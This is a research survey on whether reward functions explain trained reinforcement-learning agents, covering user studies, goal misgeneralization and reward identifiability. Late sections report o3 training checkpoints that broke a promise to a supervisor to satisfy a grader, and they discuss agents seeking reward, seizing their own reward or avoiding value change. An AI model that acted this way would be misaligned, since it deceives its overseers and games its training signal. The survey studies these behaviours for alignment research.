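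*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a test that avoids the circularity. Researchers train a separate agent on each of several rewards in the same environment, then show people a situation with an explanation and ask which goal the agent was pursuing. The correct answer is the reward used in training, so researchers know it without inferring it from the Q-values. The test assumes that each agent learned to pursue its training reward.

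### Adding what would have happened

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) compared bars with videos that show the seven steps after the agent's chosen action alongside the seven that would have followed its second-best action. Participants again named the priorities of driving agents. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw three kinds.

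| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 31% | – | 5.40 |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. The second study is weaker evidence, because people always saw the combination last and had practised by then. Amitai and colleagues report a significant advantage over the plain summary only for the combination. This is consistent with Septon and colleagues' finding that bars help, since the 14-point difference between bars and the summary favoured the bars and the groups were small (31 people with bars and 27 with the summary).

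It is less clear why the combination worked so well. According to Amitai and colleagues' description of the materials, the chart in the bars-only version showed only the chosen action, while the chart in the combined version also showed the alternative. If so, some of the improvement may have come from comparing two sets of bars, as in a reward difference explanation, rather than from the videos. Testing a group that saw both sets of bars but no video would separate the two effects.

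In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the people with two kinds of explanation did worst at several decisions. They had a time limit and maps for each of many bars, and they couldn't see the explanations when they made a prediction. Amitai and colleagues' participants had one chart and one video for each scene and could look at them again while answering. Extra information probably helps when people have time to use it.

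### What people like

The satisfaction scores in the table don't rise with the share of correct answers. The people who saw only a summary gave the fewest correct answers and the highest satisfaction scores, although the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. In the second study, 28 of the 49 people ranked the videos first, and 26 ranked the combination last, even though they did best with it. One of them called the combination too confusing. Confidence didn't differ significantly between explanations in either study.

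Septon and colleagues found similar results. Bars made people more accurate in the driving task without changing how satisfied or confident they were. In Pac-Man, satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 for the groups with bars or specially chosen moments, and 4.93 for the group with neither. A designer who chose explanations by asking users which they liked could easily pick a worse one.

This matters for interpreting the study by Nashed and colleagues, which measured only preferences. Its 189 participants watched three clips of simulated driving and ranked seven explanations of what the car did. Four came from the researchers' causal method, citing state features, rewards, transitions or future values. The other three came from earlier methods. From most to least preferred, the order was:

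1. causal explanations citing state features or future values (tied)
2. Elizalde and colleagues' explanations, which cite state features
3. causal explanations citing rewards or transitions (tied)
4. Khan and colleagues' explanations, which cite rewards
5. Wang and colleagues' explanations, which cite transitions

For each kind of information, people preferred the causal version. But they also preferred an older, non-causal explanation that cited state features to a causal one that cited rewards, so what an explanation cited seems to have mattered at least as much as how the method found it. When the researchers grouped the explanations by type, state features also ranked above future values. That result is doubtful because they counted only each participant's highest-ranked explanation of each type, and two explanations cited state features while only one cited future values.

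Other evidence suggests that people do want to hear about purposes. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain a car's behaviour in short animated scenes, and 382 others to rate 986 of the explanations. Of everything they measured, the best predictor of an explanation's rated quality was how much it seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. Even when people were asked only to describe what the car did, 38% of their responses used purposive wording, such as "in order to". Whether the writers believed a person or a computer was driving made no difference to the ratings.

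People may value purposes and still rank rewards below state features partly because of how the explanations are worded. Every explanation in Nashed and colleagues' study had the form "The car did this because of that", which suits a fact about the traffic better than an aim. A state-feature explanation can also make the purpose obvious. One of theirs mentioned that the car was two seconds from a collision in its lane and that the next lane was empty, and people already know that avoiding a crash is good. The two kinds of explanation also overlap in practice. Of the explanations that Gyevnar and colleagues' participants wrote, 73% combined at least two modes, such as a purpose and a mechanism. When writers were asked for a purpose, their explanations were about as good as when they were asked for a mechanism, and both were better than when they were asked what would have made the car act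 differently.

These writers never saw a reward function. They knew the car's destination but had to infer any other purpose from the animations. The raters could not check those inferences, so a plausible guess could score as well as a correct one. The study shows that people like explanations that mention purposes, but it does not show that access to the real reward makes such explanations better.

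The evaluation of CEMA comes closer to testing that, because the purposes CEMA cites in its explanations come from the car's actual reward components. Gyevnar and colleagues had 200 people rate CEMA's explanations alongside the best-rated explanations written by other people. On a 5-point scale, the human explanations scored 0.16 lower on average, a difference the researchers report as not significant. When nothing identified which explanations were CEMA's, the gap was 0.22 and significant. But CEMA also explains by mechanism, and the study did not include a version without the rewards, so the rewards' contribution is unknown.

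### Trust

The evidence that reward explanations increase trust is weak. Madumal and colleagues compared explanations that gave causal chains with explanations that only named a relevant variable. People given causal chains predicted the agent better and found the explanations more complete and satisfying, but they did not trust the agent significantly more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that it may not be a trustworthy player, in which case low trust would be appropriate.

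In the CEMA study, half the participants answered questions about trust before reading any explanations and half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who had read them (p < .05). They had read both CEMA's explanations and human ones, so the comparison doesn't show which kind raised trust. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted self-driving cars more, but people who already trusted the cars may have rated the explanations more generously.

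More trust is only an improvement if the agent deserves it, so it is more useful to ask whether an explanation helps people decide when to trust the agent. The 382 raters in the study of purposes answered roughly that question, and the explanations that seemed to mention goals did best there too. But the raters were only giving their opinion. To test whether the explanations actually help, researchers would have to show people both good and bad agents and see whether trust rose only for the good ones.

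### Reading the reward function itself

Bars and causal chains explain particular actions. Researchers can also show people the whole reward function and test whether they understand it. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of explaining reward functions with different numbers of features. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but as the number of features grew, people needed more mental effort and understood less.

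Showing all or nearly all of the reward also took more effort. Apart from direct information, the most effective approach was an abstraction, which summarises the reward. For complex rewards, abstractions reduced the effort, and people rated them more favourably. The delivery robot's three numbers hardly need a summary, but a reward with a dozen terms probably does. A summary loses some detail, as when one bar for damage combines repairs and broken parcels.

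People can see a reward function and still not know what behaviour it will produce. In an experiment in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people tried to pick the reward function that would train the better agent. With only the reward functions, they were right 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward function matched the intended behaviour, they were right 93% of the time. Several complained that the reward functions were hard to interpret and that they had to rely on intuition. The group was probably small, since the reported percentages all match fractions of eleven, but the difference was large and statistically significant (p = .01).

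### True rewards and inferred ones

All the reward bars in these experiments came from a reward that the researchers knew. If the reward is hidden, an explainer may have to infer one from the agent's behaviour and base the explanation on it. To find out how much this reduces people's understanding of the agent, researchers could show two groups the same agent, give one group bars based on the training reward and the other bars based on an inferred reward, and ask both the same questions. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

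The closest work is about robots that learn a reward from people. Sanneman and Shah planned their experiments in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). Their motivation was that people can correct a robot more efficiently when they can see what it has misunderstood about their reward.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests this idea with a robot that has learned a reward that leaves one feature underspecified, such as how close it may come to a person or a laptop. In one condition, the robot carries out a movement based on this reward and then asks for a demonstration of the right behaviour. In another, it names the feature it is unsure about. The researchers infer a new reward from each person's demonstrations, use it to choose movements, and score those movements with the true reward. The explanation always names the right feature, so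 the experiment tests only whether people can use a correct explanation.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to preference questions, in which a person says which of two movements is better. A robot carrying coffee has to keep the mug upright and stay close to the table but away from a laptop and a person. Participants answer ten questions for each of two tasks, with or without explanations to guide their answers. The robot updates its inferred reward after every answer.

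Both experiments measure an inferred reward against the true one. But their explanations help people teach the robot, and the score depends on what the robot learns. An experiment on explaining a finished agent would have to score what people learn, including whether they can tell when the inferred reward is wrong.

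## Is a known reward enough to explain a trained agent?

Even the true reward function can mislead people about a trained agent, because training keeps an estimate of future reward but discards the expected events on which that estimate is based. The agent may also have learned to pursue something else that happened to bring reward during training.

### Values that fit two futures

Yau and colleagues prove their result about lost expectations with a small decision tree. The agent chooses twice between moving up and moving down. Moving the same way both times earns 2, and changing direction earns 1. At the start, up and down therefore both have a Q-value of 2, and the agent has two equally good plans. We can't tell from these Q-values alone which plan the agent expects to follow.

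The delivery robot has the same problem if the penalty for a slip is 15, because both routes are then worth 5. Walking from the hallway to the bay is worth 4 whichever route the robot takes next, so that value doesn't show whether the robot expects to risk a slip.

The remedy is to learn a belief map alongside each Q-value. The map holds discounted visit counts like Khan and colleagues', but the agent learns them from experience, one for every combination of state and action. Whenever training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards its target, it also moves the map $H(s,a)$ by the same fraction towards

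$$\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^*).$$

The first term counts the step the agent has just taken. The second adds the map for the best action $a^*$ in the next state $s'$. Multiplied by the rewards and added up, the counts again give the Q-value. For the robot in the hallway, the two possible maps are:

| Event | Reward | Expected number, long route | Expected number, short route |
|---|---|---|---|
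| Step in the hallway | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step on the long route | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Step on the short route | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Slip | −15 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Delivery | +10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total reward | | 4 | 4 |

The totals are equal, but the maps show which future each total stands for.

Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-value agree throughout training if both start at zero, because each update mixes the old entry and the new target in the same proportions in both tables. If the tables start with other numbers, they may disagree at first. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which start with random weights, but the maps that Yau and colleagues learned with networks still gave a readable picture of the agent's plans.

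The maps are also large. One test task, a taxi game with 500 states and 6 actions, has 3,000 Q-values, and a full map for each would take 9 million numbers in total. Yau and colleagues accept that the method suits small problems best. They suggest replacing the map of every state with a map of a few meaningful concepts, such as whether a chess piece is pinned.

The theorem is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. Someone who has all the Q-values for the decision tree and knows where each action leads can tell that an agent that has gone up will go up again, because going up is worth 2 and going down is worth 1. The Q-values leave only the first move undetermined, because its two actions are tied. Yau and colleagues found a similar tie in the taxi game, in a state where the two best actions began different routes of equal value. Ties are probably common in grids where every step carries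 the same penalty, and rare when the reward adds up many continuous quantities.

Anyone with a simulator can also run the finished policy and watch what it does, but that shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience, and it stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that this was because it expected to go bust more often than a well-trained agent did.

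The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. If the penalty for a slip is 10, the short route is really worth 10 − 2 − 2 = 6, and the robot should take it. But if by bad luck the robot slipped on 4 of its 10 training trips over the wet floor, it might value the short route at 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 and take the long one. The reward function and an accurate simulator would not explain this choice, but a belief map would show 0.4 expected slips. This seems a stronger argument for belief maps than the theorem, since it doesn't depend on ties.

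### Agents that learned a different goal

A belief map shows which events went into the agent's values, but not how the agent will behave when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that agents can keep their skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal. In its best-known example, the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

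The explanation "It runs right to get the coin" is wrong about the agent, even though it is based on the true reward and would have fitted the agent's behavior in every training level.

In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting them had usually led to reward.

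More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to go for coins wherever they were. Both remedies require the designer to know which features to separate.

The delivery robot could fail in the same way. Suppose the floor on the short route was wet throughout training, so the best policy was always to turn left, towards the long route. If the wet patch is then on the long route instead, the short route is worth 8 and the long one 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. A robot that had learned to avoid wet floors would turn right, but one that had learned to turn left would still take the long route.

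*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to the fact that ordinary training maximises average reward. If the wet patch is on the long route in only one training run out of 1,000, a robot that always turns left loses 7 in that run, or 0.007 on average, which training could easily fail to correct. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns and the most it could have earned. Minimax training minimises the largest expected regret, which is 7 for this robot. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the minimax policy.

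Later work also shows that the most recent reward may not be the only one that affects an agent's behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Some agents were trained on one goal, and others were then trained on a new goal in a second stage. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

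Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent. Using these scores, they correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. It is therefore hard to predict which feature an agent will follow.

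Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights of an object's features to get its value. In a simplified version, training on a goal changes the weights $w$ to

$$w+\frac{v^*-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where $\phi$ lists the goal's features and $v^*$ is the value that the goal reaches by the end of training. Let $v^*$ be 4 and all the weights start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 2 each. Next, train the agent on a red ring. The ring is already worth 2 because it is red, so "red" and "ring" gain only 1 each. The agent ends with weights of 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring. It would therefore prefer a black cross to a black ring, although its latest reward was for reaching a ring.

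The full model also allows for agents learning some features faster than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet fully capture the effects of order. The experiments cover one kind of network and one kind of task, but they suggest that anyone explaining an agent by its reward should ask for every reward used in its training.

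### Does reward have to be the aim?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that there was never a good reason to expect trained agents to aim at reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't already choosing actions because they lead to button presses, training has no such tendency to strengthen. Even if it later worked out what the button does, the robot would have no particular reason to press it.

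Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Some theorems guarantee an optimal policy, but only if the agent explores far more thoroughly than a real one could. Rewards that an agent never receives don't shape its behaviour, just as a very rewarding drug doesn't shape the behaviour of someone who never tries it.

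In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour systems that aim at reward, unless the reward matches the task perfectly. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might come to value the task first and then, once it understood its situation, avoid experiences that would change its values. He claimed only that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Lukas Finnveden thought Byrnes's scenario was plausible if reward and task differed only in extreme cases, such as an agent seizing control of its own reward. If they often differ slightly, he argued, thinking about the reward helps the agent get more of it nearly every time.

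Much therefore depends on how closely the reward tracks the task and how much the agent has learned about its training. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. Turner also states in the essay that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which may already have learned a good deal about rewards and graders.

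*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a process in which a motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Several kinds of motive could do equally well. An agent might want reward itself, might want something in the distant future and seek reward in order to be deployed, or might have a collection of narrow motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Which one develops also depends on factors such as pretraining and how simple each motive is to represent. If the reward is flawed, the motive the designers intended may be at a disadvantage, because an agent that exploits the flaw gets more reward.

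### Where a policy came from and what it aims at

The CoinRun agent runs right because running right led to the coin in training. This explains where the policy came from, but it is false that the agent now runs right in order to reach the coin. Researchers can test the explanation of the policy's origin by changing the reward and training a new agent, and can test what the existing agent aims at by moving the coin and watching where it goes.

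The two tests can also give different results for the delivery robot. If the designers cut the slip penalty from 20 to 5 and train a new robot, it should learn to take the short route, so the penalty helps to explain why training produced a robot that turns left. But if the original robot still turns left when the wet patch moves to the long route, it isn't aiming to avoid slips. Solving the problem again under a different reward, as Nashed and colleagues do, reveals an agent's aim only if the agent is optimal for its reward.

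Behaviour that seems to defy the reward raises both questions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, take such behaviour as their starting point. One of their examples is a group of warehouse robots that drove towards each other at high speed and swerved at the last moment. Explaining a single swerve might say more about that incident than about the habit, while explaining the whole policy would bring in everything else the robots do. Rachum and colleagues therefore define a behaviour as any function $m$ that takes a policy $\pi$ and returns a number, with higher numbers meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For a delivery robot that sees a wet floor on the long route and a dry one on the short route, a suitable measure is

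$$m(\pi)=\pi(\text{long}\mid\text{long route wet})-\pi(\text{short}\mid\text{long route wet}).$$

The measure $m(\pi)$ is 1 for a robot that always turns left and −1 for one that always avoids the wet floor. The question "Why does it take the wet route?" then becomes "Why is $m(\pi)$ high?" The measure depends only on the probabilities of actions in chosen situations, so we can calculate how a small change to the network would affect it.

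Rachum and colleagues propose a formulation and do not implement a method for answering the question. They describe how three existing methods could be adapted:

- **Data attribution** would find the training experiences that pushed $m$ up or down.
- **Shapley values** would divide the credit for $m$ among the features the agent observes.
- **Counterfactual policies** would show the smallest change to the policy that brings $m$ to a chosen level.

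Data attribution would help to explain where a behaviour came from. The other two would describe how the present policy produces it, which differs from finding its aim. Few methods are designed to do that. Rachum and colleagues sorted the papers covered by three earlier surveys and counted 105 that explain single actions, 192 that explain policies, and only 3 that explain the agent's objectives.

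A demonstration by Rachum and colleagues shows that behaviour can seem to contradict a reward and still follow from it. A simulated car lost 1 point for a collision and gained up to 0.4 per step for speed and 0.1 for keeping right. It first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, which raised its survival rate from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it sped up and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. They measured this tendency with six hand-picked situations in which the car's action led to a crash two steps later. Having to choose the situations is a weakness of the approach, because a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never meets, and a measure based on those would reveal little about its normal behaviour.

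### Checking the explanation against the agent

The most direct check is to separate the reward from whatever accompanied it in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. The result should then be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

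For agents trained by actor-critic methods, such as those in CoinRun, one should also check that the actor's choices follow the critic's value estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall permeable, the agent continued through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, even though the critic's estimate fell. Someone relying on the critic's values would have concluded that the agent's goal was the wall, when the actor was simply moving right.

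Another useful check is to compare the agent's expectations with simulated runs. If the robot expects 0.4 slips and the simulator shows 0.2, its choice may rest on a mistaken expectation, caused by unrepresentative experience or, as with HRA, by the learning rule. Agreement suggests that the agent's expectations are accurate in the present environment, but it doesn't rule out a different goal, because a robot that always turns left can predict its own deliveries perfectly.

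Language models need a different test because the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training, often rewards exactly what the developers want. A model that aims to satisfy the grader then behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate these aims by changing what the model believes. They train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership wants honesty. They train a second copy on documents that reverse these preferences. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference has more influence.

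The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: users, the grader or the leadership. It identified the right party in most tests. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested versions saved during the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

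| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before reading any of the documents, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In coding tasks, the models also became more likely over training to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

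These results support Christiano's expectation that training can make a capable model attend to what earns reward. They don't show that reward is the model's final aim, because it might satisfy the grader as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. An explanation of a model like the late version of o3 would need to include what the model believes the grader rewards, which may differ from the actual reward function.

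## What can no longer be explained when the reward is hidden?

Suppose that the delivery robot pursues its reward perfectly but its designers keep the reward secret. An observer who sees it take the long route instead of crossing a wet floor will probably conclude that it is trying not to slip. But the designers might have set no penalty for slipping and added a bonus of 4 for taking the long route, perhaps because the robot's camera doubles as a security patrol there. If the rewards for delivery and for each step are the same as before, the Q-values are:

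| Hidden reward | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 for a slip | 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 1 |
| Bonus of 4 for the long route | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 |

The robot makes the same choice by the same margin, so "to avoid slipping" and "to use the long route" fit its behaviour equally well.

Seeing the robot make mistakes wouldn't help either. A common model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta=1$, the probability of the long route is

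$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{4}+e^{5}}=\frac{e^{9}}{e^{8}+e^{9}}\approx 0.73.$$

An observer who recorded a million trips would know this probability almost exactly and still not know which reward produced it.

The two explanations have different practical consequences. If new tyres halve the chance of a slip to 0.1, a robot with the slip penalty switches to the short route, which is now worth 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. A robot with the bonus stays on the long route. A customer who wanted quicker deliveries and wrongly believed the robot had the slip penalty would buy the tyres and get no quicker deliveries.

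### Which rewards fit the same behaviour?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much of this ambiguity remains when an observer has unlimited data. For each kind of data, they look for every change to the reward that would leave the data the same. The three kinds of change that matter most for the robot are potential shaping, redistribution and changes that preserve only the best actions.

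Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, with zero for the end of the task. The new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it on leaving. For example, suppose the potential is 2, 4, 6 and 8 after the first four steps of the long route, and 0 everywhere else. The rewards along that route change from −1, −1, −1, −1, +9 to 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, but they still add up to 5.

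Redistribution changes how an action's reward depends on the state it leads to, while keeping the action's average reward the same. On the short route, a penalty of 20 for slipping, which happens with probability 0.2, gives the robot an average reward of −4. A fixed penalty of 4 for taking that route gives the same average, and so does a *reward* of 20 for slipping combined with a penalty of 10 for staying upright, because 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4. With this last reward, the robot would avoid the short route because it usually wouldn't slip there.

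The bonus for the long route combines shaping and redistribution. If the loading bay has a potential of −4 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping adds 4 to the first step out of the bay, whichever route the robot takes. If slips happen on the first step of the short route, the extra 4 cancels the average slip penalty there, and redistribution can then remove the penalty altogether. On the long route, the extra 4 remains as a bonus.

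The loosest kind of change keeps the same actions best in every state but lets the values of the other actions vary. Skalse and colleagues call it optimality-preserving. It requires a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were best under the old reward. Here $S'$ is the random next state, and $\Psi$ turns out to be the value of each state under the new reward. A slip penalty of 100 passes this test, because it only makes the short route worse. Paying the robot 1 for each step, with no slip penalty, also passes, since the long route is then worth 15 and the short one 12.

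The kind of data determines which of these changes an observer can rule out:

| What the observer knows, given unlimited data | Changes to the reward that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Q-values | Redistribution |
| Exact action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Redistribution and shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | Any optimality-preserving change |
| Runs by a Boltzmann-rational agent | Redistribution, shaping, and any change to steps the agent can't reach |
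| Runs by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states it visits |
| The total reward of every possible run | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and any change to steps the agent can't reach |

The third row assumes that the observer sees every action that ties for best. Without this assumption, even a reward of zero everywhere would fit the observed behavior, because it makes every action equally good.

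People's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour can reveal more, and surprisingly, they reveal more when people make mistakes. Suppose a person compares one step with doing nothing, and prefers the step with probability $P$. If the person's mistakes follow the same exponential rule, the reward for that step is

$$R=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Error-free comparisons show only which stretch is better, so they always leave at least the overall scale of the reward unknown. However, the result for noisy comparisons relies on unlimited data. With $\beta=1$, a person would prefer one of the robot's ordinary steps (−1) to doing nothing 27% of the time, but would prefer a step with a slip (−21) only about once in 1.3 billion comparisons.

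Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the ambiguity arises because action probabilities depend only on differences between action values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on shaping to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Neither mentions redistribution, because both assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, not on the next state.

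*Efficient Inference* also gives the logarithm of the agent's own action probabilities as an example of a reward that fits the agent's behavior perfectly but doesn't explain it. For the robot, this "reward" is −0.31 for the long route and −1.31 for the short one. The difference is 1, as it should be, but explaining the robot's choice by this reward only restates that it usually takes the long route.

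These results also assume that the observer knows $\beta$. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, points out that a rescaled reward can produce the same behaviour if the amount of noise changes to match. Doubling all the robot's rewards and halving $\beta$ would leave its probabilities at 0.73 and 0.27.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that watching an agent while it is still learning, when it tries actions that it later abandons, doesn't in general reveal more about its preferences. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, the learner's behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each state. To infer more, the observer has to assume something about how the learner makes mistakes, such as Boltzmann rationality.

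### Which ambiguities matter for an explanation?

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of an ambiguity if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. Someone who only wants to reproduce the robot's best policy in the same building can use any of the rewards above. Explanation is a less tolerant application. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly distinguish imitation, where an inferred reward need not match the agent's real one, from understanding the agent's motives, where it must.

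The size of the agent's preference survives shaping. Starting from state $s$ and passing through $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots=-\Phi(s),$$

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the same whatever the agent does first, so every action's Q-value falls by $\Phi(s)$ and the differences stay the same:

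$$Q'(s,a_1)-Q'(s,a_2)=Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2).$$

The same argument applies to a single reward component, so shaping doesn't change any bar in a reward difference explanation. Redistribution doesn't either, since it preserves averages. If the robot's designers published a chart for each of the two rewards, both would show 0 for delivery, −3 for time and +4 for a third component. Only the third bar's label would differ, "damage" in one chart and "long-route bonus" in the other. So a chart can have correct numbers and still give the wrong reason for the robot's choice. This problem is separate from the ambiguity in how a known total splits into parts.

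Changing the reward can alter the bars even if the best actions stay the same. With a slip penalty of 100, the long route's advantage in damage rises from 4 to 20. If the robot is rewarded for each step, the time bar changes from −3 to +3. An observer who knows only which route is best therefore can't tell whether the robot takes the long route despite its length or because of it.

Shaping does affect explanations of *when* the agent expects its reward. From the list −1, −1, −1, −1, +9, a reader might infer that the robot puts up with walking to make the delivery, and from 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 that it benefits from every step. Redistribution does not change these lists because the average reward at each step stays the same.

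The reverse is true for predictions about changes in the environment. Shaping preserves the best policy whatever the transition probabilities are, so it wouldn't affect a prediction about the new tyres. Redistribution can make such a prediction wrong. For example, a penalty of 116 for slipping and a reward of 24 for staying upright average −4 when the chance of a slip is 0.2. When the chance is 0.1, they average +10, and the short route becomes far more attractive than it would be under the original reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the old and new transition probabilities differ, for any average one chooses, some redistributed reward fits all the old data and produces that average in the new environment.

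This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, and the Q-values determine it uniquely. But an observer can't assume that a hidden reward has this form. A penalty for slipping, for example, most naturally depends on whether the robot slips, and so on the next state.

### Can behaviour separate goals from errors?

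So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, for instance that it is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can still infer if this is unknown too. They write about human preferences, but their formal argument covers any agent. They describe the agent as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is its reward and $p$ is its planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$.

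Any reward then fits any policy, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple pairs that work for every policy:

- The agent has no goals and just follows the policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward.

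One can also reverse any sensible explanation. The robot might be rewarded for slipping and penalized for delivering parcels, but always choose the plan with the lowest value. Reversing every reward makes the long route worth −5 and the short one −4, so this robot would still take the long route.

Testing the robot in more buildings can't rule out a reversed planner with a reversed reward, because that pair behaves the same as the original planner and reward everywhere. By contrast, experiments such as fitting new tyres can reduce the ambiguity between the slip penalty and the long-route bonus.

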